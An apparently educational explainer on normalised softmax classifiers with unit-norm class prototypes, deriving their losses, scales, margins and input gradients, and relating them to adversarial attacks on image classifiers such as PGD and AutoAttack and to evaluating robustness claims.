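# Normalised softmax classifiers with unit-norm class prototypes and their adversarial robustness

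## Softmax classifiers and adversarial attacks

A softmax classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes by giving each class a probability. It is the standard design for image recognition, but an attacker can often make it choose the wrong class by changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice. A normalised softmax classifier is a variant that scales the vector it computes from an input and the vector it stores for each class to length one, so that it compares only their directions. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) built this variant into a defence against such attacks in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*.

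### Features, logits and class prototypes

The network has two parts. A stack of layers turns the input x into a list of numbers z, the feature vector. A last, linear layer then turns z into one score per class. For each class k this layer holds a weight vector w_k, with as many entries as z, and a single number b_k, the bias. The score, or logit, is

a_k = w_k·z + b_k

where the dot stands for the inner product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

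p_k = exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

The probabilities are positive and sum to one. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and therefore the largest probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The loss is close to zero when p_y is close to one, and it grows without limit as p_y falls towards zero.

Why read w_k as a class prototype? Among all feature vectors of a given length, the one with the highest inner product with w_k points exactly along w_k. So w_k marks the direction in which the features of an ideal member of the class would lie, and the classifier in effect looks for the prototype that z resembles most. In a standard softmax the reading is only approximate, because lengths count as well as directions:

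w_k·z = ‖w_k‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_k

Here ‖·‖ is Euclidean length and θ_k is the angle between z and w_k. The length of w_k affects only the logit of class k, so it can shift the decision towards or away from that class. The length of z multiplies every logit equally, so without a bias it cannot affect the predicted label, as Pang and colleagues point out.

For example, suppose a classifier has two-dimensional features, no bias, and three classes with prototypes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Suppose also that class 1 is correct and z points in the direction (0.8, 0.6). The cosines between z and the prototypes are then 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8.

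| Length of z | Logits | Probabilities | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.6, −0.8 | 0.49, 0.41, 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 4, 3, −4 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 16, 12, −16 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.02 |

Class 1 wins in every row and the angle stays the same, but the probability of class 1 doubles as z gets longer. A network can therefore lower its loss on an input it already classifies correctly just by making z longer. With a bias of b_2 = 0.5, the winner would depend on the length of z. Class 2 would win at length 1 (1.1 against 0.8) and lose at length 5 (3.5 against 4). Stretching the prototype of class 2 to length 1.5 would make class 2 win in every row. A normalised softmax drops the bias and the lengths of z and the prototypes, so its logits are the cosines multiplied by one positive number called the scale.

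### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to a correctly classified input x but receives a wrong label. Two common measures of closeness are the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single entry, so a limit of ε lets an attacker alter every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a limit on it allows large changes to a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers often use ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 for ℓ2, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

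Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated perturbation limit. The measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. A weak attack will therefore make a vulnerable model look robust.

The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, but can still train a substitute model on those outputs, attack the substitute, and use the resulting examples against the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports testing this method on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries, the classifiers misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%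 of the crafted inputs, respectively.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a label the attacker chose in advance. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers proposing defences usually test against untargeted attacks because a model that resists all of them also resists targeted ones.

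### Following the gradient

An early explanation of why tiny changes suffice came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Consider a linear score w·x over n input entries, and let m be the average size of a weight. An attacker who moves each entry by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raises the score by εmn. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however many entries there are, while its effect grows with n. Deep networks, they argued, are linear enough for the same trick to work on them, with the gradient of the loss with respect to x (the input gradient) in place of w. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

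x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

With ε = 0.25, this single step raised the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier to 99.9% on the MNIST handwritten digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and after each one moves the result back inside the limit, an operation written Π:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾)) )

Under an ℓ2 limit, each attack step uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's sign. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images per dataset. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does.

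Even if that is right about the search for a high loss, cross-entropy may be the wrong loss to maximise. Both forms of the PGD step use only the gradient's direction, so a small gradient is not a problem in itself. But the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as p_y approaches one, and a computer eventually rounds it to exactly zero, which leaves no direction to follow. The table above shows how easily a classifier can get p_y close to one without changing any of its decisions.

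Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had already moved away from cross-entropy. Their attack looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen label t, by minimising the size of δ plus a constant c times an objective f. Of seven candidates for f, the one they adopted works on the logits directly:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} a_i − a_t, −κ )

The number κ sets how confidently the model must err before the search stops pushing. On MNIST, with target classes picked at random, this kind of objective produced changes with an average ℓ2 size of 3.47, against 4.35 for cross-entropy. The cross-entropy gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example, so a constant c large enough to get the search moving was far too large by the end. For untargeted attacks the usual form of the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) loss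 is

CW = max_{j≠y} a_j − a_y

which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

The C&W loss still depends on the size of the logits. In the three rows of the table it is −0.2, −1 and −4, though the decision is the same. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed that dependence by dividing by another difference of logits. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

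DLR = −(a_y − max_{j≠y} a_j) / (a_π1 − a_π3)

where π1 and π3 are the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. It equals −0.125 in every row of the table. Adding a constant to all logits, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, changes neither the loss nor its gradient.

Croce and Hein ran the same improved version of PGD with three different losses on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with C&W and 48.53% with DLR. The models were identical, so the gap of more than five points between cross-entropy and DLR comes entirely from the attack.

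### AutoAttack

To spare researchers the tuning of attacks by hand, Croce and Hein combined four of them, with fixed settings, into a suite called AutoAttack:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε. At preset checkpoints the algorithm halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and resumes from the best point so far.
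- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes t, on the loss −(a_y − a_t) / (a_π1 − (a_π3 + a_π4)/2).
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, approximate the boundary between two classes by a flat surface and project onto it. The estimated distance to that surface is a difference of logits divided by the size of the difference of their gradients, so a constant factor on the logits cancels.
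- **Square Attack**, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, is a black-box method and uses no gradient. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the correct class's lead over its best rival shrinks. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Of the four, only APGD-CE is affected by multiplying the logits by a constant. Square Attack, for example, only compares logit margins, and multiplying them by the same positive number doesn't change which is smaller.

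Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. None of its four attacks was reliable on its own, though some were much more reliable than others. Targeted APGD-DLR was always less than 12 points behind the best of the four, whereas APGD-CE was 89 points behind on its worst model. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test and do not present it as the ultimate attack.

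### Adversarial training

The most durable defence so far is to train on the attacks themselves. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem over the network's parameters θ:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, in practice a run of PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the adversarial examples just found. Training alternates between the two, so the examples are updated as the model changes. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a version with single FGSM steps, which needs less computation, and it cut one MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The PGD version has held up under much stronger tests. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the model by Mądry and colleagues from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, a small correction by the standards of the field.

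Making a classifier more robust lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that makes this trade-off adjustable. TRADES adds a penalty to the loss on the clean input, with weight 1/λ, based on how far an attack can move the model's prediction. Raising that weight from 0.1 to 5 reduced a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and increased its robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64%.

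### Gradient masking

A defence can also score well by leaving the attacker without useful gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* introduced the term gradient masking for this. Adversarial examples still exist, but an attacker who follows the gradient does not reach them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) traced the effect to operations that are non-differentiable or numerically unstable, to randomness at test time, and to very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

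Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient obfuscation: a one-step attack does better than an iterative one; a black-box attack does better than a white-box one; random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss; attacks with no limit on the perturbation succeed less than 100% of the time; and the success rate does not rise as ε grows. Any of these is good reason for suspicion, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not capture every case and cannot serve as a conclusive test.

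Each defence also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is one designed around how that defence works. A single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, which no number of failed attacks can establish. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences, almost all of which their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks, and broke every one. Often the inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks, which limits what a good AutoAttack score can prove.

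Normalisation needs this kind of scrutiny because removing vector lengths changes both how the network learns to place its classes and the size and direction of the gradient that PGD follows. Higher robust accuracy could therefore mean that the classifier is harder to fool, or only that some attacks are less effective against it.

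## How unit-norm features and prototypes turn cross-entropy into a loss on cosines

Normalised softmax comes from face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The people photographed are usually not in the training data, so no class in the network's last layer corresponds to them. The system instead computes a feature vector for each photograph, scales both vectors to length one, and answers "same person" if the cosine between them exceeds a threshold. Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa (2017) pointed out in *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* that researchers trained these networks as ordinary softmax classifiers on a fixed list of people, with a loss that depends on the lengths of the feature vectors, even though the system discards those lengths at test time.

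### How the loss falls without better angles

In the three-class example of the previous section, the loss fell as z got longer. To see when this happens in general, write z as r·u, where r is its length and u its direction. Without a bias, dividing the top and bottom of p_y by exp(a_y) gives

L = log( 1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−r (w_y − w_j)·u) )

If the classifier gets the input right, every product (w_y − w_j)·u is positive, so every term in the sum shrinks as the feature length r grows. *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017) states the same property. For a misclassified input, at least one term grows with r, so the loss eventually increases.

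Ranjan and colleagues found traces of this difference in a trained face network. Sharp frontal faces had long feature vectors, while blurry faces and extreme poses had short ones. When the researchers sorted groups of images from the IJB-A face benchmark by feature length (below 90, 90 to 150, above 150), verification was worst when both members of a pair had short features and best when both had long ones. That comparison alone can't show that the loss is the cause, since blurry faces are harder to match whatever the training method. They got better evidence by retraining the same network with the feature length held constant, which raised accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test with 6,000 pairs of photographs, from 98.1% to 99.28%.

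A low loss also does not guarantee that the classes are far apart in angle. *Learning Towards the Largest Margins* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proved that if either the features or the prototypes can have any length, the loss can approach zero while the prototypes are arbitrarily close together. For example, if two unit-length prototypes are only 10° apart and every feature vector points exactly along its own prototype, the loss drops to 0.01 once the features have a length of about 300. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, does not prevent this. As *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes, a network can shrink its last-layer weights and enlarge its features by the same factor, which reduces the penalty and leaves the logits unchanged.

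*Feature Incay* treated long features as useful and proposed an extra loss term to lengthen them further. Face verification methods instead removed feature length from the loss.

### Building the loss in four steps

The standard logit has four ingredients: two lengths, an angle and a bias. The table shows what remains after each step.

| Step | Logit of class k | The label depends on | The probabilities depend on |
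|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | ‖w_k‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_k + b_k | angles, both lengths, biases | angles, both lengths, biases |
| Drop the bias | ‖w_k‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_k | angles, prototype lengths | angles, both lengths |
| Normalise the prototypes | ‖z‖ cos θ_k | angles | angles, feature length |
| Normalise the features | cos θ_k | angles | angles |
| Multiply by s | s cos θ_k | angles | angles, s |

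**Dropping the bias** makes the boundary between any two classes pass through the origin, so the length of z no longer affects the label. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that all the biases are equal when normalised cross-entropy is at its minimum on balanced data. Equal biases cancel in the softmax, so removing them at that minimum changes nothing. Away from the minimum, biases can reduce accuracy if the logits span a narrow range. With a scale of 0.5, a network that Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified 54.28% of its training images correctly with its learned biases and 57.00% without them. At scales of 16 and above, training accuracy was 100% either way.

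**Normalising the prototypes** removes the effect of their lengths on the class boundaries. When lengths are free, the boundary between classes i and j lies where ‖w_i‖ cos θ_i = ‖w_j‖ cos θ_j, so the class with the longer prototype gets more than half of the angle between the two prototypes. With unit prototypes, the boundary bisects that angle. *SphereFace* (2017) calls the resulting loss "modified softmax". The predicted label now depends only on angles, but the network can still lower the loss by lengthening z.

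**Normalising the features** does not change the predicted labels once the biases are removed and the prototypes have unit norm, but it changes the probabilities and therefore what the network learns. Ranjan and colleagues' L2-constrained softmax uses this step alone, fixing the length of z at a constant α and leaving the prototypes and biases free. A theorem by Zhou and colleagues shows that this is not enough to force the classes apart, because the prototypes can grow longer instead.

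**Multiplying by s** restores a usable range of logits, for reasons that the next-but-one heading takes up. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *NormFace*, put all four steps together. The result is the normalised softmax:

p_k = exp(s cos θ_k) / Σ_j exp(s cos θ_j)

L = −log p_y = log( 1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−s (cos θ_y − cos θ_j)) )

The loss now depends only on the differences between the true class's cosine and each of the others, multiplied by a scale s that is the same for every input. Setting s to 1, 5 and 20 gives exactly the same probabilities as the lengths 1, 5 and 20 of z in the table of the three-class example. But the network can no longer reduce the loss on easily classified inputs by lengthening z. It can reduce the loss on a given input only by turning the feature vector or moving the prototypes.

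Pang and colleagues call the second step "weight normalization", which is also the name of a different technique introduced by Tim Salimans and Diederik Kingma in 2016. The 2016 technique writes a weight vector as w = g·v/‖v‖ and learns the length g separately from the direction v to speed up training. Applied to the last layer, it would leave each class a free length g_k, and the logit would still be g_k ‖z‖ cos θ_k. It changes how the optimiser reaches a given set of weights but, unlike setting every length to one, doesn't change which classifiers are possible.

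### The nearest prototype on the sphere

After normalisation, u and all the ŵ_k are points on a sphere of radius one. Expanding the squared distance between two of them gives

‖u − ŵ_k‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖ŵ_k‖² − 2 u·ŵ_k = 2 − 2 cos θ_k

The distance falls whenever the cosine rises, so choosing the class with the largest cosine is the same as choosing the nearest prototype. The probabilities have the same reading. Since s cos θ_k = s − (s/2)‖u − ŵ_k‖², and the constant s cancels in the softmax,

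p_k ∝ exp( −(s/2) ‖u − ŵ_k‖² )

Each class's probability thus decays with squared distance from its prototype, at a rate that s sets and that all classes share.

The region of class k is the part of the sphere nearer to ŵ_k than to any other prototype. The boundary between the regions of classes i and j is where u·(ŵ_i − ŵ_j) = 0. In three dimensions, this is an arc of a great circle halfway between the two prototypes. In the space of unnormalised feature vectors z, each region becomes a cone with its tip at the origin. *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* (2023) illustrates this with two prototypes at (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the boundary is the diagonal line between them.

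The three-class example has prototypes at 0°, 90° and 180° on the unit circle. The region for class 2 therefore runs from 45° to 135°, and the regions for classes 1 and 3 span 135° each. The input with direction u = (0.8, 0.6) is at about 37°, in the region for class 1 and about 8° from the boundary with class 2. Rescaling the logits doesn't change this angle. An attacker has to rotate u by at least 8° to change the label, and the size of the pixel change needed to do that depends on the layers that compute u.

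### Why the cosines need a scale

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so without a scale the largest possible gap between two logits is 2. Consider ten classes with prototypes spread as evenly as possible, so that each pair has a cosine of −1/9, and an input whose feature vector points exactly along the prototype of its class. No input could be better placed. With s = 1 its probability is

p_y = e / (e + 9e^(−1/9)) = 1 / (1 + 9e^(−10/9)) ≈ 0.25

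and its loss is about 1.38, compared with 2.30 for guessing uniformly. With s = 15 the exponent becomes −50/3, and the probability falls short of 1 by only about 5 in 10 million. More classes make matters worse. With 1,000 classes and s = 1, the same perfect input gets a probability of about 0.003.

When Wang and colleagues first normalised both features and prototypes, the network failed to converge, although normalisation is differentiable. A loss with such a high minimum still produces gradients for correctly classified inputs that are about as large as those for misclassified ones. Ranjan and colleagues saw a similar failure at α = 1, where LFW accuracy was 86.37%, well below standard softmax. Reducing α shrinks the range of the logits. They attributed the failure instead to the limited surface area of a small sphere, which can't be quite right, since shrinking a sphere changes no angle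 on it.

### The lowest possible loss

An individual input can in fact do better than 0.25. If the nine other prototypes all pointed directly away from its own, its probability at s = 1 would be 0.45. But those nine classes would then share one direction, and nothing could tell them apart. The useful limit is therefore on the average loss over all classes. For K classes with equally many inputs, it is

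average L ≥ log( 1 + (K−1) exp(−sK/(K−1)) )

For one input, the proof defines D as the true class's cosine, cos θ_y, minus the mean of the other K − 1 cosines.

1. An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). So the sum in the loss is at least (K−1) exp(−sD), and L ≥ g(D), where g(D) = log(1 + (K−1) exp(−sD)).
2. Let w̄ be the mean of all K unit prototypes. Rearranging the definition gives D = K/(K−1) · u·(ŵ_y − w̄). Since u has length one, D is at most K/(K−1) · ‖ŵ_y − w̄‖.
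3. The function g is also convex, so by the same inequality the average loss is at least g(average D). And g decreases, so an upper limit on the average of D gives a lower limit on the loss.
4. The squared lengths ‖ŵ_k − w̄‖² average to 1 − ‖w̄‖², which is at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lengths themselves then average at most 1, so the average of D is at most K/(K−1). Putting that into g gives the bound.

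Wang and colleagues derived their bound by assuming that every feature vector coincides with its class prototype. Zhou and colleagues objected that this need not hold during training. If the prototypes are (0, 1) and (1, 0), for instance, the best feature vector for the first class is (−0.71, 0.71). It points further from the second prototype than (0, 1) does, which increases the gap between the two cosines from 1 to 1.41. The proof above follows Zhou and colleagues and does not need the assumption.

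The loss equals the bound only if every step of the derivation holds with equality. This requires the prototypes to average to zero, each feature vector to equal its class's prototype, and all the wrong classes to have the same cosine. A feature vector's cosines with the K prototypes then sum to zero, and the cosine with its own prototype is 1, so each of the others is −1/(K−1). The prototypes therefore form a regular simplex, which is two opposite points for two classes, three points 120° apart for three, and the corners of a regular tetrahedron for four. Networks with a standard softmax also tend towards this arrangement late in training, which researchers call neural collapse.

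A simplex of K points needs at least K − 1 dimensions. Ten classes fit easily into the 512-dimensional features of a common image network, but the tens of thousands of people in a face dataset do not. The bound still holds for them, though no arrangement reaches it. Zhou and colleagues note that the most widely spaced arrangement then has no general formula, and that mathematicians know it for only a handful of cases. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) calls the arrangement that replaces the simplex a "Softmax Code". Even when there are enough dimensions, the theorems treat features as vectors that can be placed freely, whereas a real network has to produce them from images.

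### Choosing the scale

Solving the bound for s gives the smallest scale at which the average loss can be as low as −log p:

s = (K−1)/K · log( (K−1) p/(1−p) )

For ten classes and p = 0.9, this is about 4. Ranjan and colleagues derived a similar rule, log(p(K−2)/(1−p)), from prototypes placed at right angles or opposite each other. It gives 11.7 for their smaller training set of 13,403 people, and L2-constrained softmax started to beat standard softmax at about α = 12. For their larger set of 58,207 people, the rule gives 13.2, but accuracy improved only above α = 30. The rule assumes fewer than 1,024 classes, twice the number of feature dimensions. Both sets have more, so the agreement on the smaller set may be partly luck.

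Ranjan and colleagues tried letting the network learn the scale α, but the incentive to inflate the features reappeared as an incentive to inflate α. On the smaller set, they measured the share of matching IJB-A pairs the system accepted when it wrongly accepted one non-matching pair in 10,000. The share was 55.3% with standard softmax, 69.8% with a learned α, and 74.4% with α fixed at 24. On the larger set, the learned α did as well as the best fixed one.

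If the scale is too large, the loss can almost vanish while an input is still close to its decision boundary. At s = 64, a typical value in face recognition, the example input 8° from its boundary has a loss of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so further training barely moves it. Li and colleagues counted how many passes through MNIST a network needed before every cosine was close to its ideal value. The count was 28 at s = 2, 180 at s = 7 and 2,083 at s = 9.5, although they used a looser tolerance for scales of 5 and above. They fitted an exponential curve to the counts at larger scales, consistent with their proof that convergence slows exponentially once every training input is classified correctly.

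Zhou and colleagues measured the consequence on CIFAR-10 as the smallest angle between any two prototypes, which for a ten-class simplex is 96.4°.

| Loss | Smallest angle | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 81.7° | 94.12% |
| NormFace, s = 10 | 94.4° | 94.16% |
| NormFace, s = 20 | 74.3° | 94.09% |
| NormFace, s = 64 | 36.5° | 94.01% |

The accuracies are nearly the same, but at s = 64 the normalised classifier left a much smaller angle between its two closest classes than standard softmax did. Normalisation makes well-spread prototypes the only optimum, but doesn't guarantee them, because the scale determines how near training gets to that optimum. When Zhou and colleagues added a term that directly rewards a larger gap between the true class's cosine and the highest other cosine, the angle at s = 64 rose to 93.9°. The network could evidently reach the wider arrangement,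 but cross-entropy alone had become too flat to take it there.

### Margins

A margin is another way to keep the loss from vanishing too early. During training it replaces the true class's cosine with a smaller number, so that an input has to clear its boundary by some distance before the loss becomes small. The rest of the loss stays the same:

L = −log [ exp(s ψ(θ_y)) / ( exp(s ψ(θ_y)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s cos θ_j) ) ]

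The methods differ in the function ψ:

- **SphereFace** multiplies the angle: ψ(θ) = cos(mθ). The original version normalises only the prototypes, so ‖z‖ stands where s does here. Because cos(mθ) starts to rise again beyond θ = 180°/m, the method continues it from there with a function that keeps falling.
- **CosFace** subtracts from the cosine: ψ(θ) = cos θ − m. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, normalise both features and prototypes, to remove variation in length before they apply the margin.
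- **ArcFace**, which Jiankang Deng and colleagues presented in 2019, adds to the angle: ψ(θ) = cos(θ + m).

The table shows how differently these act on the example input, with s = 20. The last column lists the angle at which class 1 ties with class 2 during training.

| Version | ψ(θ_y) | Loss | Training boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.80 | 0.02 | 45° |
| CosFace, m = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 36.9° |
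| ArcFace, m = 0.2 radians | 0.66 | 0.24 | 39.3° |
| SphereFace, m = 2 | 0.28 | 6.40 | 30° |

The input lies at 36.9°, which is exactly on CosFace's training boundary and well on the wrong side of SphereFace's. At test time there is no margin, so the boundary is back at 45° in every case.

In theory, margins don't change where the classes should end up. Zhou and colleagues proved that, for balanced classes and enough dimensions, NormFace, CosFace, ArcFace and a SphereFace with normalised features all have the same optimum, the simplex arrangement. A margin affects only how strongly training pulls towards that optimum, and the pull is not always stronger in practice. In their CIFAR-10 experiments at s = 20, CosFace improved the smallest angle from 74.3° with no margin to 91.2°, but ArcFace reduced it to 54.0°.

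The defence by Pang and colleagues uses the CosFace version. Their formula subtracts m from the cosine, although they call the margin "angular", which suggests ArcFace. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) gives the defence's settings as m = 0.2 and s = 15. Pang and colleagues introduce s to help numerical stability in training and leave it out of their prediction formula. Leaving it out doesn't change the predicted label, but it does change the gradient that an attacker computes.

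## The input gradient under standard and normalised softmax

An image affects the loss only through its feature vector z, so the input gradient splits into two parts. One is the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of z with respect to x. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which feature i changes with pixel j. The other is the feature-space gradient g, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The chain rule combines them:

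∇ₓL = Jᵀ g

Multiplying by Jᵀ, the transpose of J, converts a direction in feature space into a pattern of pixel changes. Switching from a standard to a normalised softmax changes g immediately, but J belongs to the earlier layers, so it stays the same until the network is retrained.

### The standard gradient

Written in terms of logits, cross-entropy is L = −a_y + log Σ_j exp(a_j). The derivative of the second term with respect to a_k is exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j), which is p_k. The first term adds −1 for the correct class only. So

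∂L/∂a_k = p_k − 1[k=y]

where 1[k=y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Since a_k = w_k·z + b_k, the gradient of a_k with respect to z is w_k, and therefore

g = Σ_k (p_k − 1[k=y]) w_k

∇ₓL = Jᵀ Σ_k (p_k − 1[k=y]) w_k

The biases influence this gradient only through the probabilities.

Because the probabilities sum to one, the coefficients p_k − 1[k=y] sum to zero. The coefficient of w_y is minus the total probability of the wrong classes, which gives a second form that Pang and colleagues also prove:

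g = Σ_{j≠y} p_j (w_j − w_y)

Each wrong class j contributes a push away from the correct prototype and towards its own, in proportion to its probability. The weights on the wrong-class prototypes always add up to the size of the weight on w_y, so they shrink together as p_y approaches 1. This corrects the argument in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025) that the w_y term nearly disappears when p_y is close to 1, so an attack starts by approaching other prototypes rather than leaving the correct one.

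### The derivative of a unit vector

In a normalised softmax the logits depend on u = z/‖z‖, so the chain rule needs one more factor, the Jacobian of u with respect to z. The length ‖z‖ is the square root of Σ_m z_m², and its derivative is

∂‖z‖/∂z_j = z_j/‖z‖ = u_j

Applying the quotient rule to u_i = z_i/‖z‖ gives

∂u_i/∂z_j = δ_ij/‖z‖ − z_i u_j/‖z‖² = (δ_ij − u_i u_j)/‖z‖

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. As a matrix, with I for the identity,

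∂u/∂z = (I − uuᵀ)/‖z‖

Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, give the same derivation for models that compare text by cosine similarity.

The matrix P = I − uuᵀ is a projection that maps any vector v to v − (u·v)u. It removes the component of v along z and leaves the component perpendicular to z, which has length ‖v‖ sin φ, where φ is the angle between v and z. In particular, Pu = 0, because making z longer does not change u.

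For a single class, the gradient of cos θ_k with respect to z is Pŵ_k/‖z‖, which has length sin θ_k/‖z‖. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) state this result for pairs of feature vectors in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*. The cosine is most sensitive to a small movement of z when z is at right angles to the prototype, and its sensitivity is zero when z points exactly along the prototype.

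### The normalised gradient

The logits are now s ŵ_k·u, so the gradient with respect to u is s Σ_k (p_k − 1[k=y]) ŵ_k. Multiplying by the Jacobian of u, which is symmetric and so equals its own transpose, gives

g = (s/‖z‖) (I − uuᵀ) Σ_k (p_k − 1[k=y]) ŵ_k

∇ₓL = (s/‖z‖) Jᵀ (I − uuᵀ) Σ_k (p_k − 1[k=y]) ŵ_k

Here p_k is the softmax probability of class k, computed from the logits s cos θ_k. A CosFace margin subtracts a constant from one cosine, so it changes only the p_k in the formula.

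Take two classes with prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), a feature vector z = (4, 3) of length 5, class 1 as the correct class and s = 10.

For the standard softmax:

1. The logits are 4 and 3, so p_2 = 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.269.
2. The gradient is g = 0.269 × (−1, 1) = (−0.269, 0.269).

For the normalised softmax:

1. The direction is u = (0.8, 0.6) and the logits are 8 and 6, so p_2 = 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.119.
2. The inner product of (−1, 1) with u is −0.2. Projecting therefore gives (−1, 1) + 0.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.84, 1.12).
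3. Multiplying by s p_2/‖z‖ = 10 × 0.119/5 ≈ 0.238 gives g = (−0.200, 0.267).

The standard gradient has length 0.38 and the normalised gradient 0.33, and their directions differ by about 8°. If the two features were the pixels, an ℓ2 attack would take steps about 8° apart, but an ℓ∞ attack would take the same step in both cases because both gradients have signs (−, +).

With a real network between pixels and features, an 8° angle between the two gradients in feature space can become a large angle or almost none between the input gradients. In an example with two pixels, one pixel change alters the length of z and another rotates it. If z responds ten times as strongly to the first change as to the second, the two input gradients are 55° apart. If it responds ten times as strongly to the second, they are less than 1° apart.

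### What changes in the gradient

Normalisation projects out the radial component of the feature-space gradient g, leaving g perpendicular to z. A step along g therefore turns z without, to first order, changing its length. *Deep Metric Learning with Spherical Embedding* (2020) proves this for any loss built from cosines or from distances between unit vectors. Feng and Watanabe checked it on two trained text-retrieval models using Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the loss is to a quantity. The Fisher information for the length of a document's vector was about 10⁻²⁰ with cosine similarity and between 10⁻³·⁵ and 10⁻² with ordinary inner products. This property holds only in feature space. A pixel change in the direction Jᵀg moves z by JJᵀg, which in general is not perpendicular to z, so an attack on a normalised classifier can still change the length of z as a side effect.

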